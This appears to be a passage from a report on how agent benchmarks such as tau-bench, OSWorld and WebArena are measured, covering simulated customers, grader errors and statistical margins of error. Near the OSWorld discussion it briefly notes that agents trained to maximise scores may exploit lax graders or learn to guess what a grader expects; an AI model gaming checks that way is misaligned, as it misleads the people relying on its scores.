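| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
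| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

The last row shows why a single index can mislead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's writing was very unlike a person's and its index value is among the lower ones, but it reproduced the agent's success rates as closely as one group of people reproduced another's. The calibration error is more relevant for a reader who only wants to know whether a benchmark's success rate would be similar with real people, but it has little weight in the index. For example, cutting DeepSeek-V3.1's error to the human level would raise its index by less than one point.

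The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations when people played the customers. With most general-purpose simulators, it succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" in which the simulators volunteer information, stay cooperative when the agent makes a mistake and rarely get annoyed. This explanation is plausible, but they did not vary these behaviours one at a time, so their results don't show which ones raised the success rate. The word lists used to measure the fourth dimension also count irritated or accusatory language anywhere in a conversation, not only right after an agent's error.

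### Disagreements between customers and the grader

The survey also asked people whether the agent had completed their task. They said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader scored zero. By the study's totals, that is 127 of 180 conversations, or about a quarter of all 495. They also said the agent was unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the conversations that the grader gave full marks.

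The grader may have been right in some of these 127 cases. A participant may not notice that the agent exchanged the wrong item, and mistakes have no real consequences in a role-play. But some tau-bench tasks are faulty, and a customer can have good reason to be satisfied with a result that the grader rejects, such as an alternative solution that the expected database does not allow for. An agent that correctly refuses a refund can also get full marks from the grader even though the customer does not get what they wanted. Of the conversations in which people said that policy had prevented the task, 81% got full marks.

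The ratings for efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were almost the same whether the grader had passed or failed the agent. The database check is therefore worth keeping if a company cares about incorrect refunds, but the company would have to ask customers to find out whether they will come back.

A benchmark can't safely substitute a simulated customer's ratings for those of real people. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher than people's by 55% of the scale for the agent's human-likeness and by 18% for its overall performance, though it was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task. tau-bench doesn't use the simulated user's opinion in its score, but some other benchmarks have a language model judge the interaction.

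### Errors in both directions

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied fewer tasks with a wider range of people. They first ran all 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the user model. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure averages three runs, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.5 points, so the first two are indistinguishable. The gap of almost nine points between the lowest and highest is less likely to be noise. If two companies test their agents with different user models, their scores could easily rank the agents in the wrong order.

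To compare simulated customers with real people, the researchers chose 18 retail tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. They set each task's level by how many of five attempts with a simulated customer had succeeded, from none to all. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then each completed four tasks with the same agent.

The agent's average success rate on these tasks was 50% with simulated customers and 45.2% with US participants, but the gaps on particular tasks were much larger. On the hardest tasks, where every simulated attempt had failed, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On tasks with 60% success in simulation, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Simulation also overestimated success on the easiest tasks in all four countries.

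Part of this pattern arises because the researchers sorted tasks by the same five simulated attempts that they then compared with people. A task that the agent can complete 30% of the time will still fail five times in a row in about one case out of six, and would then count as one of the hardest. New attempts at such tasks would tend to succeed more often with any customer, human or simulated, while new attempts at tasks that happened to succeed five times would tend to succeed less often. Chance selection doesn't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39.0%, although that figure comes from only three tasks. Zhou and colleagues largely avoided the problem by defining difficulty as the average over all their simulators.

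The two studies are compatible. Seshadri and colleagues also found inflated scores on average, with the underestimates concentrated in the hardest tasks. If most of a benchmark is easy or moderately hard for an agent, the overestimates will outweigh the underestimates in its overall score. This probably applies to Zhou and colleagues' agent, which completed most of its tasks even with people. The size of the inflation should still vary, because the studies used different agents, user models and task selections. The 77.8% figure is also the highest from a large set of simulators, so subtracting 14 points from every published tau-bench score would be a mistake.

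### Which customers the simulator resembles

The US participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for AAVE speakers.

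The simulator's 50% almost exactly matched the average for one group and was more than ten points too high for the other. A company that relied on the simulator would miss this difference in service. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% versus 33.4%, but that age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. Because race and dialect went together among the people recruited, the study can't show how much of the gap comes from the wording of the messages.

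Differences between countries were smaller. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the agent's success rate was 46.2% in India, 43.7% in Nigeria and 43.5% in Kenya, and these differences were not statistically significant. All participants wrote in English, and because they typed, the results don't reflect accents or other difficulties of speech.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators to see whether the agent or the user caused each failure. The agent caused 48.9% of the failures with simulators and 24.5% of those with people. Users caused 40.0% of the failures when they were simulated and 62.2% when they were real. Developers who study failures in simulation will therefore find many wrong tool calls but few of the misunderstandings that real users introduce.

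The results from human participants are also imperfect, because participants were acting out somebody else's request and some probably misread it or skipped a detail. A real customer may explain her wishes badly, but she already knows what they are. Agents may therefore succeed less often with paid role-players than with real customers, although real customers may be less patient. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by using a language model to judge how well participants played their roles and discarding the conversations it rated poorly.

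### Does the simulator follow its instructions?

A simulated user can also fail by not following the benchmark's instructions, which is a separate problem from not behaving like a real person. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured this on 375 tasks from the tau-bench family, covering telecom, airline, retail and banking. It tested seven user models, with GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout.

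Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task, based on the user's private instruction and the general rules for simulators. One rule tells the user to wait until the agent asks for a piece of information. The same model later checked each conversation against the criteria. If conversation *i* has *m* criteria *c*ᵢ₁ to *c*ᵢₘ, its grade *f*ᵢ is 1 when all of them pass and 0 otherwise. The User Fidelity Score is the average grade over *N* conversations:

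UFS = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ.

| User model | Agent's success rate | User Fidelity Score | Cost of the user per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% | $0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% | $0.025 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% | $0.018 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 75.2% | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 59.9% | $0.014 |

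The same agent's success rate varied by 15.2 points depending on which customer it served. The user broke at least one rule in 24.4% of the successful conversations. One simulated telecom customer said it was turning off its phone's flight mode but never did, and the agent still passed.

The most common fault was giving information too early, as when a customer opened with a name and telephone number that the agent should have had to request. Early disclosure lowered the agent's success rate by 4.3 points on average, though the direction of the effect varied between user models and subject areas. In successful conversations, it saved the agent about one tool call. If the same holds for Zhou and colleagues' agent, early disclosure alone is unlikely to explain the inflated "easy mode" scores, and the simulated users' patience or clearer answers may matter more. Users abandoned or changed the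 goal less often, but doing so lowered the success rate by more than 50 points.

Jain and Sandhu state that they measure how well simulated users follow the task's rules, not how closely they resemble people. The two can conflict, since a person in a hurry may give her name and number in the first message, and many people overlook a request or misremember an order. The ideal user on UserProxyBench follows its assigned role consistently, which helps make tests comparable but gives little indication of how the agent would fare with the public.

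The fidelity scores also depend heavily on a language model's judgement. Jain and Sandhu separately checked 658 telecom conversations without a language model judge and found 54 in which the user had skipped a required action on the phone. Of those 54 conversations, 23 had passed every criterion.

### Attempts to make simulators more human

Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated users behave more like people with a prompt that asked GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back, and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional language became rarer instead of more common. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. This was a small trial of one prompt, so a better one might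 succeed.

Seshadri and colleagues also had mixed results. Asking the simulator to be less polite reduced the calibration error for AAVE speakers by 4.9 points but increased it for speakers of Standard American English by 2.4 points. Giving the simulated customer a name and city from the participant's country reduced the error for India, barely changed it for Nigeria and increased it by 8.6 points for Kenya.

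More elaborate personas have the same problem. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) tested several methods against 483 of Zhou and colleagues' human conversations, in which the agent had succeeded 61% of the time. PPol generates personas with programs and refines those programs according to how realistic the personas are. RealUserSim extracts written descriptions of users from real conversations. CUE, the paper's own method, converts a past conversation into a numerical profile and then into short instructions for the simulator. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the agent's success rate with each method and its success rate with real people.

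| Method | With Llama 3.1 8B | With GPT-5.4 mini | With Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulator | 21 | 9 | 21 |
| PPol | 45 | 22 | 34 |
| RealUserSim | 43 | 11 | 32 |
| CUE | 35 | 9 | 12 |

With Gemini, a language-model judge found PPol's conversations much harder to tell from human ones than the plain simulator's, but PPol's success rate was further from the true rate. CUE clearly beat the plain simulator with only one of the three models. A persona can make a simulated customer sound more natural, but it can also make the task harder or the customer less cooperative than real people are.

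Another approach is to train a model specifically to write as users do. Most language models are trained to be helpful assistants, which prepares them poorly to play users who explain badly what they want. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to take the user's side of a conversation and found that they matched human behaviour better than assistant models playing users. On tau-bench, however, their UserLM-8B reached an index of only 62.0, and it sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

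The agent succeeded less often with each of the four specialised models in Zhou and colleagues' study than with people. The researchers attribute this to the models struggling to follow complex role-play instructions, and the models' low index values support that explanation. The models were small, so the result doesn't rule out training specialised simulators. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) extends this approach by training a simulator to write a private assessment of the assistant's last answer before each message. The assessment uses only faults that a user could notice, and the aim is to match people's ratings as well as their wording.

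Progress in simulating users is hard to judge because realism scores can miss serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), a separate team from UCLA and Arena, deliberately broke a simulator in ten ways, such as making it pursue the wrong goal, accept broken work or favour one agent over the others. Three earlier sets of measures each detected only five or six of the faults, and none caught the favouritism.

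The team also tried the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index on five of these faults. It scored between 0.55 and 0.61 at separating sound simulators from broken ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test used long sessions in which people build things such as web apps, so the index may do better on customer-service conversations, where its designers tried it. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own measures detected all ten faults, but the same team designed both the measures and the faults.

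### Simulation with a smaller human check

Simulators are still useful because they are cheap, as the table of user models shows, and can repeat a conversation as often as a researcher likes. Measuring pass^8 on tau-bench's 115 retail tasks takes 920 conversations. Simulating the customer with Gemma 4 31B would cost about $16. Seshadri and colleagues allowed their participants 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, so the same test with people would take them around 140 hours. Each attempt at a task would also need a different person, because someone who had already done the task would know what the agent was going to ask.

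*The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) argues that a simulator doesn't need to be perfect to be useful, and that a perfect one would be about as hard to build as human-level AI. An imperfect simulator is enough for many purposes. If a developer changes an agent's prompt and its success rate with the same simulated customers falls from 70% to 40%, that is useful evidence that the change made the agent worse, even if neither rate would hold with real people.

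Comparisons between agents are also safer than absolute scores, provided that the simulator misjudges all the agents by a similar amount. The tau-bench studies, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues and by Seshadri and colleagues, can't confirm that it does, because each had people talk to only one agent. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated part of their study with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that the order of the simulators stayed largely the same, but they did not collect new human conversations for it.

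They recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each subject area. Benchmark reports should then state whether the agents ranked in the same order with people as in simulation. The number of human conversations needed depends on the question. With 100 conversations and a success rate near 60%, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten points, which is small enough to detect the largest inflation that Zhou, Sun and colleagues found. Distinguishing two agents whose success rates differ by five points would take roughly 740 conversations per agent, or somewhat fewer if both served the same people on the same tasks.

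### Letting people set the tasks

The human studies of tau-bench still gave participants a script. *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets people write their own desktop tasks. A person chooses a Windows or Ubuntu computer, opens files or websites on it, and writes a task. Two anonymous agents attempt the task on identical machines. The person watches both, decides whether each was correct, and votes for the better one or a tie. The platform reveals the agents' names only after the vote.

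After filtering, the researchers had 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents. They ranked the agents with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent *m* a strength *β*ₘ and sets the probability that agent *L* beats agent *R* at

Pr(*L* beats *R*) = exp(*β*_L) / (exp(*β*_L) + exp(*β*_R)).

Each published score is 400 log₁₀(exp(*β*ₘ)) + 1000. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 1167, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lowest, at 829. This difference implies that Claude Sonnet 4 would beat Gemini 2.5 Pro about seven times in eight. The best agents now available are much better than these, but the comparison with older benchmarks is still informative.

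CoAct-1, an agent that writes code as well as using the mouse, completed 60.1% of tasks on the repaired version of OSWorld. In the arena, people judged it correct 41.8% of the time. It ranked fifth there, though its exact place is uncertain because it had only 110 votes. Wang and colleagues found that CoAct-1 often chose code for jobs that needed only a few clicks. They also note that its coding errors did not show in the screen recording, so it seemed to people to fail for no reason. UI-TARS-1.5 ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld but below it in the arena.

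People's own tasks averaged about 17 words. They were shorter and more ambiguous than those in OSWorld or WebArena, and more of them had no single right answer, which makes the agent's questions valuable. Agents in the arena can pause to consult the person, and those that did so once or twice had the highest win rates. Agents that never asked or asked many times did worse. The number of questions also depends on the task, so this doesn't prove that an extra question would win votes. But the pattern is consistent with the kind of request that tau-bench has to exclude, where the customer has not yet decided what she wants.

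The arena has limitations too. Of the 1,058 people, 821 were paid crowdworkers who had to think of a task, rather than people who already had work they needed done. Voters sometimes preferred an agent that failed but made visible progress. When three new annotators labelled 100 of the recorded runs, their agreement on correctness was fairly good (0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but annotators can agree and still all miss an error such as a wrong cell in a spreadsheet. New users also keep bringing new tasks, so a developer can't compare last month's agent with this month's on the same tasks.

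## How many tasks there are and what they can show

Unlike Computer Agent Arena, a benchmark with a fixed list of tasks lets developers compare agents on the same work. But somebody has to write and check every task and pay to run it, so most lists are short, which lets luck affect the score. An agent that completes 27 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks might well complete 23 or 31 of another 50 written in the same way.

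### The margin of error on a success rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. Each task then gives a result of 1 or 0. If the success rate is *p*, a single result has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and averaging *n* independent results divides that variance by *n*. The standard error of the success rate is therefore

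SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

and the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. For a score of 54% on 50 tasks, the standard error is √(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) = 0.070, which gives a margin of about 14 percentage points.

| Result | Tasks | Margin (95%) | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on tau-bench airline, 54% | 50 | ±14 points | 40% to 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld, 83.5% | 361 | ±4 points | 80% to 87% |
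| Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, 20.6% | 108 | ±8 points | 13% to 28% |

*TAU-bench Airline*, a page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists scores on 50 tasks. The top eight entries range from 48% to 56%, a difference of four tasks, and each comes from a single run, so the scores don't establish which is best. The prices are more informative, since o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 both scored 54%, but their runs cost $14.56 and $180.49 respectively. Fifty tasks are still enough to detect a large difference. The page also lists o3 at 20%, presumably with the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, and chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 34 points.

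The formula breaks down at the extremes. It gives an agent that completes all 50 tasks a standard error of zero, as if the agent could never fail. A better approach is to find the highest true failure rate *f* that would still give the agent a 5% chance of a perfect run. Solving (1 − *f*)⁵⁰ = 0.05 gives *f* = 5.8%, so an agent that fails about one customer in 17 could still get a perfect score.

Whether the margin of error matters depends on the claim. If a developer says only that one agent completed more of these 50 tasks than another in a particular run, there is no sampling error, because the claim covers only those tasks. A company that wants to know how the agent will handle its own customers has to allow for at least the margin above. The tasks also have to resemble its customers' requests, which the formula doesn't measure. Benchmark designers choose tasks deliberately, so the interval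 shows only how results might vary across other tasks they could have written, and those could all leave out the same situations.

### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Agents tend to fail the same tasks, so a comparison between two agents is more precise than their separate margins suggest. If agent A completes 60 of 100 tasks and agent B completes 50, their scores differ by ten points. Treating the scores as unrelated samples gives this difference a standard error of √(0.24/100 + 0.25/100), or 7.0 points. The margin is then ±14 points, so B might be the better agent.

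We learn more by comparing the agents task by task. Suppose both agents complete 47 of the 100 tasks and both fail 37. A alone completes 13 of the other 16, and B alone completes three. If *D*ᵢ is A's result on task *i* minus B's, then *D*ᵢ is 1 on 13 tasks, −1 on three and 0 on the rest. Its variance is 16/100 − 0.10² = 0.15, which gives a standard error of √(0.15/100), or 3.9 points. A's lead is now between about two and 18 points, so B is probably not better.

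Miller gives the general relation, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two agents' results:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*ρ* SE_A SE_B).

In the example, *ρ* is about 0.69. If the agents agreed no more often than chance, *ρ* would be zero and the paired comparison would be no more precise than the unpaired one.

*OpenGameEval* (2026), a benchmark for programming inside a game engine, has 84 core tasks, and each of 13 models attempted every task 16 times. For a typical pair of models, a paired comparison of these results has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 9.2 points. With one attempt per task and no pairing, the gap would have to be about 22 points for the same chance, if both models succeed about half the time.

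A paired comparison requires the result of each task, which two published percentages don't provide. Small leads are also weak evidence because agents behave differently from one run to the next. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports two runs of the same system on tau2-bench's retail tasks, three days apart. The average score did not change, but the 95% interval for the change ran from −7.0 to +7.3 points.

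### Tasks that share a template

WebArena has 812 tasks to OSWorld's 361, but they come from only 241 templates, an average of 3.37 tasks per template. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a template that asks the agent to create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another, with only the two sites changing from task to task. An agent that can't handle one version may well fail the others, so extra versions add less information than tasks from new templates would.

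To see how much less, suppose that every result has variance *σ*², that each template has *m* tasks, and that results from the same template have correlation *r*. Results from different templates are unrelated. The variance of the average is the sum of all variances and covariances divided by *n*². There are *n* variances, and each task has a covariance of *rσ*² with *m* − 1 others, so

Var = (*nσ*² + *n*(*m* − 1)*rσ*²) / *n*² = (*σ*²/*n*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

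Statisticians call the last factor the design effect. Dividing *n* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of unrelated tasks that would give the same precision. With *r* = 0.5, WebArena's design effect is 1 + 2.37 × 0.5 = 2.18, so its 812 tasks have an effective sample size of about 370. For an agent with a success rate near 50%, the margin of error grows from ±3.4 to ±5.1 points.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the evidence from other tests varies widely. Miller compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for related questions. The adjusted error was three times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. It was 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into many languages, and this implies a correlation of roughly 0.28. In *OpenGameEval*, whose tasks share 11 game scenes, the correlation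 within a scene was zero, but tasks that share a scene are less closely related than tasks that share a sentence. Zhou, Xu and colleagues point out that tasks from one WebArena template can require quite different actions, so there is reason to expect a correlation below 0.5.

Other web benchmarks use templates too. *VisualWebArena* (2024), which adds tasks that depend on images, has 910 tasks from 314 templates. Miyai and colleagues wrote 117 templates for WebChoreArena's 532 tasks.

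| Benchmark | Tasks | Templates | Effective size if *r* = 0.25 | Effective size if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 910 | 314 | about 620 | about 470 |
| WebArena | 812 | 241 | about 510 | about 370 |
| WebChoreArena | 532 | 117 | about 280 | about 190 |

Tasks can be related without sharing a template. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lists corrections to tau-bench's airline tasks, and two of the corrected tasks begin by cancelling the same reservation. All 50 tasks also follow the same airline policy, so an agent that misreads one rule about baggage can fail several of them.

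Published margins often don't account for such connections. Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, according to a summary in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), so the correct margins would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

### What repeated attempts add

A researcher who can't write more tasks can run the existing ones again, but results from repeated attempts at the same task are correlated, because a hard task is still hard the second time. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office assistants in simulated workspaces, the correlation was 0.48.

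The design effect also applies here, with *m* now the number of attempts per task. Eight attempts at each of 50 tasks give 400 results. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.48, the 400 results are as precise as 400 / (1 + 7 × 0.48), or about 92, single attempts at different tasks. Running eight times as many attempts therefore less than doubles the effective sample. Even unlimited attempts at the 50 tasks would be only as precise as single attempts at 50 / 0.48, or about 104, different tasks. *ClawsBench* calculates its margins by resampling whole tasks, because treating every attempt as independent would make them too narrow.

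Repeated attempts are more useful for measuring reliability, which tau-bench does with pass^k. For an agent that succeeds in six of eight attempts, pass^4 is C(6, 4) / C(8, 4), or 0.21. The simpler calculation, raising the success rate to the fourth power, gives 0.75⁴, or 0.32, which is about 50% higher.

The shortcut gives too high a figure on average because lucky runs raise it more than unlucky ones lower it. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has a 0.25 chance of succeeding twice in a row. In two attempts, it succeeds twice in a quarter of cases, once in half of them and never in the remaining quarter. Squaring the observed success rate gives 1, 0.25 and 0 in these cases, while the combinatorial formula gives 1, 0 and 0. Weighted by how often each case occurs, the squared rates average 0.375 and the formula's results average the correct 0.25.

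Raising a benchmark's overall success rate to a power produces a different and often larger error. If GPT-4o had the same 61% chance of success on every retail task in tau-bench, its pass^8 would be 0.61⁸, or 2%, instead of about 25%. GPT-4o must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and very weak on others. A company that can tell which requests are which could benefit by giving the agent only those it handles dependably.

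Repeating the same tasks doesn't put the agent in new situations. If no airline customer in the benchmark travels with a pet, a thousand more runs won't show whether the agent knows the rules for pets.

### An agent that does nothing and other faults in tau-bench

The calculations so far assume that tasks are graded correctly. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined ten popular benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in how they judged results and seven had flaws in the tasks themselves. In one of their tests, an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent based on GPT-4o.

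The empty agent passed because some customers ask for things the airline's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. This is true of 19 of the 50 airline tasks and about seven of the 115 retail tasks. If an agent scores 54% on the airline tasks and its 27 successes include all 19 of these, it has completed only eight of the other 31. A further 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks check only for a piece of text from the database, so an agent could pass them by sending the customer the entire database.

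Zhu and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark designers. Its items include a program that can solve each task automatically, comparisons with suitable baselines, and measures of statistical significance. Running an empty agent takes almost no effort and would have exposed the airline problem before release.

Other faults in tau-bench also lower scores. Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon reviewed every airline and retail task. In one retail task, the expected solution exchanges an item for the identical item, which the shop's policy prohibits. In an airline task, the expected solution issues a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy requires the agent to change or cancel the booking first. An agent that follows the policy fails these tasks. The team estimated that such errors limited scores to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail ones. It also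 found that the simulated customer's instructions had too little detail in 31 airline tasks and 53 retail tasks. For example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two, and the grader accepts only one.

The team corrected the tasks and tested three models on both versions, averaging three runs each:

| Model | Airline tasks, original | Airline tasks, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
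| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

GPT-5 moved from last place to first. The original scores were close enough that chance could have affected their order, but GPT-5's 34-point gain is too large to attribute to luck. Some of the gain may come from clearer customer instructions, which make the tasks easier as well as fairer.

Researchers at Princeton went further and removed the doubtful tasks. Their page *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps the other 26. Scores on the smaller set are less precise, since a score of 54% has a margin of ±19 points on 26 tasks and ±14 on 50.

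Sierra has since made more than 75 fixes to the benchmark's airline, retail and banking tasks, according to its release notes for tau3-bench, the 2026 version. The fixes corrected problems such as wrong expected actions, ambiguous instructions and impossible constraints. Harbor's *tau3-bench* listing gives the new version's size as 375 tasks in four subject areas, so the fixes would cover about a fifth of the set if each concerned a different task. Sierra credits Amazon's audit and contributions from outside developers, including several from Anthropic, a company whose models the benchmark tests. Such companies have more reason to look for tasks on which their agents fail unfairly than to report tasks on which their agents pass by mistake.

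### Changing tasks and wrong verdicts in OSWorld

Repairs to OSWorld make progress harder to track. Epoch AI's reviewers found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, and noted that a major update in July 2025 changed most instructions and grading functions. The benchmark's makers had changed about another 10% of the instructions by the time of the review. If a repair makes an impossible task possible, a model that hasn't improved can score higher than before. Comparing older agents with newer ones therefore requires rerunning the older ones on the updated benchmark.

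Deciding which errors are serious is partly a matter of opinion. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers inspected every task, the other checked a random sample, and the published shares reflect how often they agreed. They disagreed about a request to align "the first textbox" on three slides. It could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides several boxes form a single group. One reviewer thought the request was too ambiguous to resolve, while the other guessed the intended meaning. Guessing could not resolve some other tasks, such as one in which a user asks for films they haven't seen from the "IMDB Top 30 list", because the reviewers could find no such list.

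Changes to websites can also break a grader, even if nobody edits the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of OSWorld's 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because sites had changed their layout, addresses or functions. This lowered one agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points. Across all 361 OSWorld tasks, the 13 broken ones would lower an agent's score by at most 3.6 points.

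Another kind of audit checks whether graders judged recorded runs correctly. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 150 runs that graders had marked as failures on five benchmarks. Two language models reviewed all of them, and two groups of people reviewed 104, including all those on which the models disagreed. The researchers concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done what the user asked, and in seven the task was broken.

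| Benchmark | Failures checked | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 10 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 |
| AssistantBench (open-web questions) | 23 | 5 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 |
| WorkArena (business software) | 24 | 0 |

The margin on the overall figure runs from 10.4% to 22.0%, and the samples for single benchmarks are too small to rank the benchmarks. The reviewers also differed on the 104 shared cases, where one language model marked 7.7% of the verdicts as wrong and one group of people marked 20.2%.

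Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their result can't show how often graders pass bad work. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a check of both successes and failures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on OSWorld. Its reviewers examined every run marked as a success and found no grading mistakes. Among the failures, two annotators agreed that 34 should have passed. In one, the agent had to identify a mountain in a photograph and rename the file after it. It chose "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the grader accepted only "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg".

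This finding is compatible with Epoch AI's discovery that some graders are too lax, such as one that would accept a spreadsheet zoomed out to 10%. A lax grader causes an error only when an agent produces the bad result that the grader fails to catch, and an agent asked to zoom out a little will normally do something sensible. Agents trained to maximise their scores may produce such bad results more often. On present evidence, OSWorld's graders underrate agents more often than they overrate them.

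WebArena's grading can both underestimate and overestimate agents' performance. Miyai and colleagues found that the grader rejected some reasonable answers to vague instructions. Zhu and colleagues found that it accepts answers padded with irrelevant material, and that its language-model judge accepts an empty reply when the correct answer is "N/A". They estimated that these errors overstate performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

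Faulty tasks matter more as agents get better. Suppose a grader always rejects correct work on 30 of 361 tasks. An agent that scores 60% fails 144 tasks, and the faulty ones make up about a fifth of its failures. An agent that scores 83.5% fails only 60, and half of those failures are the grader's fault. If a laboratory then trained its next model to pass those 60 tasks, half of them would reward guessing what the grader expects, such as a particular file name, rather than using a computer correctly. *VeriCUA* (2026), which tests an automatic checker for such agents, offers a hint that some recorded failures are the grader's fault. The checker passed 28 OSWorld runs that the official grader had failed, and the official grader was wrong in about 18 of them.

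### The cost of a larger set

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on their 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or less than $2 per run. A thousand tasks would be affordable at that average, but the cost varies widely between models. *TAU-bench Retail* reports that one pass through tau-bench's retail tasks cost $6.80 with GPT-4o mini and $1,135.22 with a preview of GPT-4.5.

Long tasks cost far more to run, with the best run in *OSWORLD 2.0* costing about $72 per task. Halving its eight-point margin of error would take four times as many tasks, or 432, and raise the cost of a run to about $31,000. Confirming small differences between models is even more expensive. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 18.2%, a gap of fewer than three tasks. An 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size would require about 1,300 tasks, even in a paired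 comparison with results as closely correlated as in the earlier example. Running both models on those tasks would cost nearly $140,000.

Writing the tasks is also slow. For OSWorld 2.0, a coding agent first writes tests for the grader. Two people then independently complete the task and check that the scoring matches the instruction. Finally, several strong agents attempt it, and the designers look for valid solutions the grader rejects and shortcuts it accepts. In one example, the user wants the shortest walking route but the grader checks only the stops, so a driving route would pass. A person takes a median of 1.6 hours per task, so the two human solutions alone take roughly 350 hours for 108 tasks.

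Many researchers therefore run only part of a benchmark. *Pack Light, CarryOn* (2026), which tests a way to manage an agent's memory, uses all of OSWorld 2.0 for its main result but only 40 of the 108 tasks for additional comparisons. A success rate of 20.6% on 40 tasks would have a margin of error of about ±13 points. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) samples tasks from several benchmarks to save money, and its margins range from ±1 to ±14 points.

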